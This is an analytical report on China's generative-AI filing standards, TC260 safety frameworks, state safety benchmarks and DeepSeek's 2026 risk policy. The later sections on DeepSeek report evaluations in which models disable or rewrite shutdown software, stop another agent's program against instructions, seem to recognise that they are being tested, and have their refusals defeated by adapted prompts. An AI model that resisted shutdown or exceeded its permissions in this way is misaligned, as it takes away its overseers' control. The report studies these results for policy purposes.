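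Two smaller question banks test whether the model refuses the right questions. One contains questions it should refuse, such as obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. The other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass by having its model refuse all political questions.

| Test | Size of bank | Size of sample | Result required |
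|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, checked by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Safety of answers, checked by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
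| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |

The sizes are minimums. The main numerical change from 2024 is that the 2025 standard combines two software checks on the answers. Companies previously had to run one check with keywords and one with a classification model, each on its own sample of 1,000.

If a company tests its chatbot with question banks and samples of the minimum size, the chatbot may give up to 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000 in the main test. It may also answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse up to 15 of the 300 it should answer. Up to 160 of the 4,000 sampled items of training data may contain forbidden material.

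These pass marks apply to all the risks together, so a model can pass despite failing completely on one of them. Suppose the chatbot will write terrorist propaganda for anyone who asks but behaves perfectly otherwise. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank were about terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. The chatbot would fail all 25 and still pass with 97.5 percent. If 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank were about terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. The chatbot would answer those 12, refuse the other 288, and pass this test too, with a refusal rate of 96 percent.

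Officials might catch such a chatbot in their own tests, and they would have good reason to stop it. But the example shows that a company can report excellent scores without addressing a specific danger.

### Frontier risks in the requirements

The 31 listed risks do not include frontier risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or models that deceive their users or escape human control. Some of the broader items could partly cover these risks. For instance, instructions for making a pathogen might count as content that endangers national security or another person's health. But a company can write its 20 or 50 questions on such an item without asking about pathogens, and the list does not require it to measure how much its model would help an attacker.

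The 2024 document did mention these dangers in its general provisions. There, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. However, a company's assessment had to cover only chapters 5 through 8. This passage was in chapter 4, so it could affect the report only if the company chose to discuss it.

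The 2025 national standard leaves out the passage, which was the closest the filing requirements came to frontier safety. TC260 was giving more attention to loss of control in its risk framework that same year, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that officials lost interest. TC260 may have decided to keep long-term risks in the framework and use the filing standard for what companies already knew how to test.

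Some of the remaining requirements could help with more serious dangers. Companies must look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behavior, and prepare emergency measures. Zhang and colleagues think China could build on its assessment before release, continuous monitoring and rapid response to address more severe threats. The existing institutions would be useful for this because officials already have early access to models and can delay a launch.

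The scoring would have to change, though. Suppose TC260 added help with biological weapons as a 32nd risk, with the minimum of 20 questions. About ten of them would appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model that gave dangerous help on all ten could still score 99 percent. A tolerance of 10 percent may be reasonable for rude or inaccurate answers, but a single correct answer about a pathogen could cause a disaster. Regulators would need a separate limit for such questions, and probably specialists to judge the answers.

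For now, a developer gets no credit under the filing standard for testing its model for dangerous biological knowledge. Assigning its engineers to work on keyword lists and political questions instead would better prepare it for the CAC's review.

### Whether a safety record makes filing easier

There is no public evidence that a company's safety record or pledges make its filing faster or easier. The Interim Measures, the Guangzhou guide and the two sets of technical requirements contain no shorter route for companies that have signed the AIIA pledge or tested for frontier risks. The lawyers in Bit Wise's account described large differences between cases, but Bit Wise attributed these to poorly formalized procedures that changed from month to month.

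Officials have enough discretion to favor a company. Under the 2024 requirements, a company could report that it had not met a provision, describe what it had tried and present a plan for meeting it later. Its overall result would then be that it "partially" met the requirements. The document did not specify whether officials should accept such a report, so they could accept one from a developer they trusted and demand another round of changes from a developer they didn't.

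The CAC has had more ordinary reasons to make filing easier. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and was considering requiring only high-risk models to go through the full procedure. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs. The proposal the lawyer described would sort models by the risk they pose, although a system of risk categories could eventually take a developer's safety record into account.

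The public list of completed filings doesn't show when each company applied or which applications stalled, so outsiders can't compare how long signatories and similar non-signatories waited. An unwritten preference for signatories could therefore go undetected. But a secret preference would do little to encourage new commitments, because companies can't respond to a reward they don't know about.

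A company with a strong safety team might also finish filing sooner because its model needs fewer corrections. This advantage would come from doing well on the tests, whether or not the company had signed a safety commitment.

### Local governments and the filing count

City governments have their own reasons to want companies to file. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government announced that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*, 2026). When a city presents the number of filings as an achievement, its officials have an interest in helping local companies through the process. Guangzhou's guide, from the city's industry bureau, is a modest example of such help and includes a provincial telephone number for questions.

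Money would be a stronger incentive, but Shanghai's main AI subsidies for 2026 do not reward safety work or completed filings. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市"模塑申城"工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) offers three kinds of vouchers, which companies can put toward renting computing power, using another company's model or buying training data.

Other cities may pay companies directly for completing a filing. Such a bonus would reward them for bringing a product to market and satisfying the CAC, which mostly means controlling the product's content. A company that had tested its model for frontier risks would qualify for the same bonus as one that had not. To encourage safety commitments, a city would have to add a condition, such as published test results.

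### Lenient enforcement as a favor to the industry

Zhang argues that China already favors its AI companies by regulating them leniently. In Zhang's view, the Interim Measures and local AI laws give the Chinese public little protection. They mainly signal to the industry that the government wants growth, and coordinate the ministries, local governments and companies that are supposed to deliver it. As a result, Chinese companies may gain a short-term advantage over American and European competitors.

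Lenient regulation has a precedent in the United States, where the legal scholar Anupam Chander credits limited liability and weak privacy rules with helping Silicon Valley's internet companies grow. Besides the weak economy and the state's own stake in the AI industry, Zhang gives two reasons for China to be similarly lenient. American restrictions on chip exports have intensified the technological rivalry, and harms such as job losses and discrimination do not yet seriously threaten political stability. Zhang warns that rules could fall behind the technology until AI causes an accident or even a disaster.

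*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) supports part of this argument. It describes China's requirements as perhaps more onerous on paper than those of the European Union and the United States, but selectively enforced. Selective enforcement would let officials go easy on a company because of its good safety record, but also because of its size, connections or importance to the national economy.

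Evidence from the past year makes the system look less lenient. *China TMT* (2025), by the law firm Bird & Bird, reported that AI enforcement had "significantly intensified" in late 2025. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The bulletin's January issue reported the appeal hearing in China's first criminal conviction of an AI service provider, which concerned pornographic content.

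Most of the 14,000 products probably did not come from leading developers. At the end of August 2026, the country had only 1,112 filed services and 731 registered apps, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Assuming that each filing or registration covers one product, more than 12,000 of the targeted products must have been operating outside the system, even if the CAC acted against every filed service and registered app. A campaign like this can be severe for small operators without affecting the major laboratories, and the totals don't show whether this one affected any of them.

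Compliance is expensive. Companies have to maintain keyword lists and question banks, employ people to monitor the service and sometimes retrain a model several times before launch. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), filing can also affect where foreign companies host a product, which Chinese entity operates it and how they design the model. These costs probably weigh more heavily on start-ups, because a large company can spread them over many users.

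This evidence weakens the claim that Chinese regulation is lenient in general, but Zhang's argument holds up better if limited to particular risks. The campaigns and filing tests are strictest on content, the concern that produced China's early AI rules. Enforcement may also tighten or loosen as conditions change. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership sees China's technological position and economy.

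Industry-wide leniency gives companies no reason to make safety commitments, because developers benefit from it whether or not they make any. Leniency would work as a reward only if officials showed more of it to companies that did more for safety. They have little room to do this on frontier risks, because the filing standard does not require companies to test for them. They could instead tolerate more content security mistakes from responsible developers. That would be a large concession from the CAC, which treats forbidden content as its first concern, and there is no public sign that it has ever made one.

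## Writing standards and taking state-run safety tests

Officials judge model filings against a technical standard, and companies can help write future standards. A drafting role is scarcer than a filing number and could be worth more, because it lets a company influence what its competitors must do. State institutes also test models and issue certificates that developers can show to customers. Drafting roles and certificates could reward safety commitments, but only if officials favored companies that made such commitments.

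### How TC260 makes a standard

Chinese national standards are either mandatory (marked GB) or recommended (GB/T). Ministries issue standards for their own industries, and associations can issue "group standards". An idea that starts with an association can later become an industry or national standard. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance says associations can bring users and security companies together to write group standards, and even industry or national ones.

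An organization usually proposes a national AI safety standard to a working group of TC260. If the Standardization Administration approves the project, a drafting group writes the text and TC260 publishes it for comment. Experts then review the revised version before the Standardization Administration issues it.

A planned standard on grading AI risks has been in this process since September 2025, when TC260 proposed grading them by a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. In April 2026, the committee still listed the classification and grading of AI applications among its priorities for the year, according to AI Safety in China. In May, more than 350 representatives of over 200 organizations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

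Most of those organizations probably have little influence over any one standard. The drafting group has much more, and the foreword to the finished standard lists its members. A company can join the group by proposing the standard or answering a call for drafters, but it then has to lend the group its engineers, which is easier for Alibaba than for a start-up.

### What a drafter gains

Companies that help draft a standard learn early what it will require. Suppose a group is writing a rule that AI agents must record every action they take. A company in the group can build this logging into its next product, while a competitor outside the group may have to redesign a finished product after the rule appears.

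Companies that help draft a standard can also influence its wording. A company whose model refuses 96 percent of dangerous requests has a reason to argue for a pass mark of 95 percent rather than 99. Even if it loses the argument, its name appears on an official document, which may impress customers and local officials.

Money seems to matter less. Local governments could pay companies for drafting standards, but Shanghai's main AI vouchers for 2026 cover only computing power, models and training data.

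There is no public evidence that TC260 considers a company's safety record when it chooses drafters. Technical skill, size and existing contacts would be more ordinary reasons to choose a company. TC260 could make drafting a reward for safety by reserving places for companies that publish their test results.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding in practice

A recommended standard can become hard for companies to ignore once a regulation depends on it. China's 2022 rules on deepfakes required companies to label certain AI-made content, and a technical standard the next year clarified how to do so. A company could ignore the standard only if it had another way to convince officials that its labels were adequate. The filing standard, GB/T 45654-2025, works in much the same way.

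Planned standards can take effect quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, four months after its first risk framework. By October, some of the planned standards on labeling were in effect, according to Sheehan and Singer.

Even a document that is not a formal standard can affect how officials treat a company. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed TC260's latest framework on state television in September 2026. Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces the interview, in which Wen called the voluntary framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Wen also expected companies that follow it to win more trust from users. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) translates Wen's point about enforcement more cautiously, as something regulators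 "may" do.

### The 2019 joint pledge and the rules that followed

The joint pledge on self-discipline that the AIIA drafted in 2019 is the main historical example of industry promises that came before regulation. Singer writes that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and created the pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that the recommendations were the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

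The text of the draft pledge gives this claim little support. New America's full translation mentions neither recommendation algorithms nor deepfakes. Companies would promise, for example, to make AI decisions explainable and help write standards at home and abroad, and principles this broad could have preceded almost any AI regulation.

A separate AIIA project has a stronger link to the rules. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) found that the CAC asked the alliance in early 2019 to set up a committee on AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee, which chose recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as two of its three subjects.

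The committee wrote a different pledge for recommendation algorithms, in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also drafted technical requirements for algorithms in news and finance, and by 2020 the alliance was certifying news recommendation systems. The committee's work on deepfakes was less advanced. It asked companies for examples of software that made or detected deepfakes and began writing methods to evaluate the detectors.

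The CAC's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms resembles this second pledge. It gave users the right to turn recommendations off and required companies to "actively transmit positive energy". But the CAC had already included similar ideas in a broader regulation in December 2019, during the committee's first year, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the CAC took these ideas from the committee.

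Other parts of the rules had different origins. State media had been attacking the news app Toutiao over its algorithm since 2016. China's antitrust regulator probably added the provision on monopolies. Advisers who helped draft the regulation told Sheehan that a 2020 magazine exposé had prompted the protections for delivery workers. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee also called for rules on both technologies.

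Sheehan concludes that the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technologies and try out possible rules. This claim is more modest than Singer's and fits the evidence better. The regulator had also commissioned the work, so the alliance was helping develop an official project rather than persuading a reluctant state to regulate.

Companies still had a good reason to take part, because the committee's workshops and certificates showed them where regulation was heading well before the CAC published its draft in August 2021. The alliance now has a similar committee for AI safety, founded in September 2023 under Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the earlier one. If the CAC draws on its work too, companies that join early could again get a head start.

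### How frontier risks entered TC260's framework

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, each describing frontier risks in more detail than the last. The framework is guidance for ministries, standards writers and developers.

| Version | Frontier risks | Examples of proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Access to knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons; a future AI beyond human control | General principles and countermeasures |
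| 2.0, September 2025 | Terrorists' use of AI to learn about weapons; criminal use of open models; loss of control | Removal of sensitive training data; emergency shutdown; risk grading |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Autonomous cyberattacks; deception of evaluators; AI that improves itself | A risk management framework for agents; supervised trials; shared norms on catastrophic risks |

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) was partly a diplomatic document, meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build international consensus. Geopolitechs compares it to a declaration and Version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life, such as keeping the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version.

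The second version also deals more directly with weapons. TC260 recognized that a model may learn dangerous facts from its training data, and advised developers to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Its advice on open models was much less substantial. It proposed a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

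In version 3.0, TC260 treats loss of control as a problem that has begun to appear in tests, citing industry reports of incidents such as models breaking into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that humans may fail to predict or control the result. It adds that others can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy.

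Despite these warnings, TC260 still calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" in the same document. It is also unclear how far the leadership shares the technical experts' concerns. In a July 2026 speech, Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, terms that also appear in the framework, and made his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. But DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that the speech does not show whether China's leaders worry about alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) in the way foreign safety researchers do.

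The CAC guided work on all three versions. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in a cyberspace research academy, a CAC technical center, other research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The announcement does not name the companies. Alibaba and Huawei had contributed to the previous version, so their influence on the framework predates the latest concerns about agents.

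Agent security may be the quickest way for frontier risks to enter formal standards. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report mostly covers practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A company that already uses such limits would have a head start if they became compulsory.

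### The ethics guideline of May 2026

In May 2026, TC260 released the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0 at a conference in Nanning. The drafters included Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). TC260 describes the document as principle-based and for reference, so companies have no legal duty to follow it.

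The guideline tells organizations to keep human control over AI applications and to prepare for emergencies. It also covers job losses, energy use and emotional dependence on chatbots, and advises users to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life". These provisions address broader social concerns than the filing standard does, but they don't test for dangerous capabilities.

Drafting the guideline brought the companies some favorable publicity. An Alibaba executive, Zhou Jingren, used the occasion to describe the company's ethics committee for large language models. The guideline encourages an open-source ecosystem with better security. Support for open source suits Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish model weights, but it also fits government policy, so it is not good evidence that they influenced the text in their favor.

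DeepSeek's role is the most interesting because the company, unlike Alibaba and Huawei, was not a long-standing leader of the AIIA. All three had signed the 2024 safety pledge, but so had most leading developers. By May 2026 DeepSeek was one of China's best-known AI companies, which was reason enough to invite it.

### What CAICT tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and uses the AIIA to recruit companies. The original tests covered content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. Topics included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In 2025 the published results covered only hallucinations and coding models. All 15 models in the hallucination test had error rates above 10 percent.

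The coding test of July 2025 was closer to a frontier safety evaluation. CAICT examined nine models from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, all open-source. It looked for faulty code and for help with cyberattacks, and rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. AI Safety in China gives the main results on misuse:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-experts ask for attack code | Working code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes |
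| Advanced attacks on the model's safeguards | Fewer than 40% refused |
| Requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes | 53.7% resisted |

These are serious weaknesses, and anyone could already download the models. The test could help developers improve their next release, but it could not limit the use of models already released. CAICT has no power of its own to order a model off the market.

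CAICT also tests finished models for content security. With Ant Group, it examined DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive material in 6 percent of the model's reasoning, the text it produces before answering. A model could therefore give an acceptable answer after writing something a content regulator would object to.

In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. Its first-quarter results covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

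CAICT's views on loss of control also appear to have changed. In a November 2025 report, it ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority, judging it severe but unlikely in the near term. In October 2026, Hu Naying, a CAICT safety official, wrote that some frontier models had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems in the institute's tests. Hu stressed that this happened only under particular test conditions.

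Xinhua's article *AI越界警示* (2026) calls for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release and again after major updates. Hu also wants companies to correct the faults that evaluators find and then retake the test, so that industry safety commitments are put into practice. Such testing would make a promise like the 2024 pledge much easier to check. Hu presents it as a goal, which suggests that it is not yet normal practice.

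### A second state benchmark

On July 13, 2026, a research center led by MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build another safety benchmark. It would cover content safety, alignment with approved values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The center plans to combine human review with automated tests, including fuzzing, which feeds a model many unusual inputs to find failures.

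Chen reports that the benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's filing standard has the same numbers, so the center may be building a common test for the standard's list. This would fit the center's stated aim of helping industry comply with the rules. If so, the benchmark gives little attention to frontier risks, unlike CAICT's newer one.

Applications were apparently due the day after the notice appeared. A company with no previous contact with the center would have struggled to apply in time. If the deadline was that short, companies with good official connections had a considerable advantage over those that had done more safety work.

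### What a good result is worth

For CAICT's 2026 assessments, companies register, take tests in June and July, and then receive certificates. CAICT also promised to publicize the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, although it withheld developers' names in most earlier assessments. Without the names, a customer can't tell whether a company that lacks a certificate failed the test or never took it.

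Sheehan describes the AIIA and CAICT certificates as a selling point with government buyers and a guide to where regulation is going, but not as full legal protection. However, there is no public evidence of a general rule requiring government agencies or private customers to choose a model with a CAICT safety certificate.

The CAC does not appear to require a CAICT test result for filing. Taking the test might reveal problems before the company files, but a high score on deception or loss of control would not replace the required work on content.

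Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says version 3.0 of the framework combines companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical center, acknowledged in the same CNR report that China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. If regulators begin to accept outside results as proof of compliance, a certificate would become much more valuable.

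A test certificate's value as a safety incentive would depend on what the test measures. A certificate for low hallucination rates rewards a more reliable product, which companies already want to sell, while a certificate for refusing to write attack code would reward work that fewer customers ask for.

### Do drafters write rules to suit themselves?

Companies that help write rules may prefer rules they can easily satisfy. Tencent tried to influence the language of regulation in May 2020, when its research institute argued in a report that the term "deepfake" unfairly stigmatized AI-made content. The institute proposed "deep synthesis" instead and warned governments against regulating too quickly. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before, yet the CAC adopted it in the January 2022 draft regulation.

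Tencent won the argument over the word but was still regulated, and it may have regretted its success. The regulation covered many of the harmless uses that Tencent's report had described to show the technology's value, including AI-written text and image enhancement. Sheehan notes that regulators may have planned such a broad rule anyway.

Testing creates similar conflicts of interest. Ant Group develops its own models, so it is judging a competitor when it helps CAICT examine DeepSeek's. The results may be sound, but other developers would have more reason to trust them if an independent laboratory could repeat the test.

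The case for involving companies is that regulators need their knowledge. The CAC has limited technical expertise in AI and may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation. Developers know how their models fail and which tests their engineers can run. Without them, regulators could write a strict-looking standard that measures the wrong thing.

TC260 could use this knowledge without letting companies decide how safe a model must be. Developers could propose ways to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks, while independent specialists set the pass mark.

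It is harder to show that helping to write a standard makes companies comply with it. Companies that help may understand the standard better, but they may also have been the most willing to follow it already. The delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me changed their software without any known role in writing the provision on delivery workers. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in July 2022 that adjusting the algorithm had become a top priority. Both companies emphasized in their CAC filings that they had loosened delivery times, and Meituan reported choosing the longest of four estimates. Public anger and a binding rule had given them enough reason to act, though anecdotal evidence suggests that the workers' conditions remained harsh.

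## DeepSeek's official recognition and its safety record

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that Liang Wenfeng founded, has received more public attention from China's leaders than most AI developers. It also has one of the country's most specific safety policies. In December 2026 it promised not to publish the weights of its most capable models unless it finds an adequate margin of safety in its own analysis. If officials reward safety commitments, DeepSeek's honors should have come after its commitments.

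### Honors and safety measures by date

| Date | Official recognition | Safety acts |
|---|---|---|
| December 24, 2024 | | Signs the AIIA pledge |
| January 20, 2025 | Liang attends a meeting with Premier Li Qiang | |
| February 17, 2025 | Liang attends Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs | |
| July 2025 | | Reports on how it has carried out the pledge |
| September 2025 | | Describes its training data and some risks of its models |
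| May 2026 | Appears among the drafters of TC260's ethics guideline | |
| June 2026 | The national AI fund invests 1 billion yuan | |
| October 2026 | State investors supply about 27% of a funding round | |
| November 25, 2026 | | An outside evaluation that it commissioned comes out |
| December 3, 2026 | | Publishes its risk management policy |

The premier's meeting came less than four weeks after DeepSeek signed the pledge. DeepSeek also announced its V3 model two days after signing, and it released R1, the model that made it world-famous, on the day of the meeting. Officials must have invited DeepSeek before R1 became famous, perhaps because of V3. They would have sent the invitation at about the same time whether they wanted to honor the pledge or V3, so the dates alone can't establish their reason.

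The guests at Xi's meeting included the heads of the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree, neither of which had signed the AIIA pledge. Baidu had signed it, but its founder, Robin Li, did not appear among the guests. Signing was evidently neither required nor enough for an invitation, and most of the guests were better known for their technology or the size of their businesses.

DeepSeek also had little else to show on safety at the time. The *DeepSeek-V3* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalog hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the developer's safety policies as "Unknown".

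Later recognition came mostly as money. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) and becoming China's most valuable AI start-up, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that Liang personally contributed about 20 billion yuan, more than any other investor. A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* says the participants included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. State investors' share rose from 2 percent in the first round to about 27 percent in the second, according to the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi's summary of The Information's figures.

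In yuan, those shares come to roughly 1 billion in June and 28 billion in October. The national AI fund, the investor most clearly tied to government policy, put in 1 billion each time. It therefore supplied nearly all of the state money in June, but the increase in October came from companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, which may simply have wanted a stake in a valuable business. Tencent, a private company, invested 10 billion yuan in each round.

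Both rounds also came before DeepSeek's two most substantial safety measures, the outside evaluation and the December policy. DeepSeek's drafting roles are also weak evidence of a reward for safety. For example, it helped draft a generative AI safety standard, translated by the Georgetown University research center CSET, but so did Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and several universities.

### From general disclosures to outside tests

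DeepSeek's September 2025 disclosure contained little about frontier risks. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company warned of hallucinations and "abuse" and said its training data came mainly from public online information and authorized third parties. DeepSeek presented the document as a way to protect users' "right to know". The company published it around the time China's mandatory rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect, so regulation may have prompted it.

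Some outsiders found DeepSeek's description of its data too general. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 scoring of AI developers, gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data, although the report quotes DeepSeek's statements about public and licensed sources.

In 2026 outside groups began to publish more worrying results. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI found the built-in safeguards of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship model, to be brittle in high-risk areas.

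Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, then ran 34 evaluations of a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, without money or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) gives the results. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The figure fell to 2 percent when the model was explicitly told to allow shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

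DeepSeek itself paid for the next evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the August version of the flagship model. The two sides agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails, the extra safety filters that a company runs on its own servers. It compared the results with those for V4 Pro's April version and leading models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

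The August version was much safer than its predecessor. Its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

The weaknesses were mostly in its safeguards. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases to avoid being turned off, and guardrails cut this to 12 percent. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points of robustness, depending on the area, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them.

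Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently on a benchmark for resistance to shutdown, so the 40 percent figure may not predict how the model would behave in ordinary use.

DeepSeek did more by commissioning this evaluation than by signing the AIIA pledge, because it paid for a new test and gave up control over an unflattering result. The timing was less impressive, since the results came out more than three months after the version they describe. With its December 3 policy, DeepSeek is trying to have such testing done before release.

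### The policy of December 3, 2026

In the document, a 12-page summary on its website, DeepSeek reaffirms that it will keep publishing open weights. It argues that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect its models and allow users to keep their data on their own machines. The policy sets conditions for publishing them.

DeepSeek will assess four risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological dangers
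- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves

程 (2026) explains in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, for each risk, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. They then record the harm's severity and likelihood, their own uncertainty, and how much the release would add to existing risk, both by itself and cumulatively.

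Because guardrails affect a model's safety, a model needs one approval for use through DeepSeek's website or programming interface and another for the release of its weights. DeepSeek will therefore test every open-weight candidate without server guardrails in all four areas, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The policy sorts each candidate model into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with leading models that outsiders can use only through a controlled service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assigns a tier for each risk area rather than by overall benchmark rank.

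| Tier | Position in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, plus the committee's approval |

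A red line here is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. ChinaTechNews reports that the categories come from a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. For an L2 model, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that still work after release, such as changes to the model itself. For an L3 model, DeepSeek withholds the weights by default. It may publish them only if the analysis shows that the risk left after safeguards is below the red line by a recorded margin.

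According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and could instead pause, substitute a different version or remove the dangerous capability.

An AI ethics committee oversees the process. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee can invite outside experts when it considers them necessary. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release.

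Unlike the AIIA pledge, the policy sets a point at which the company must stop, as the Seoul commitments do.

### A hypothetical model in three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scores its dangerous capabilities in each area from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented, and DeepSeek's real method relies on expert judgment.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
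|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological dangers | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 70 | 58 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 40 | L2 |

The new model averages 57.5, far below the closed model's 72.5. A rule based only on the average would not account for the new model's exceptional ability in cyberattacks.

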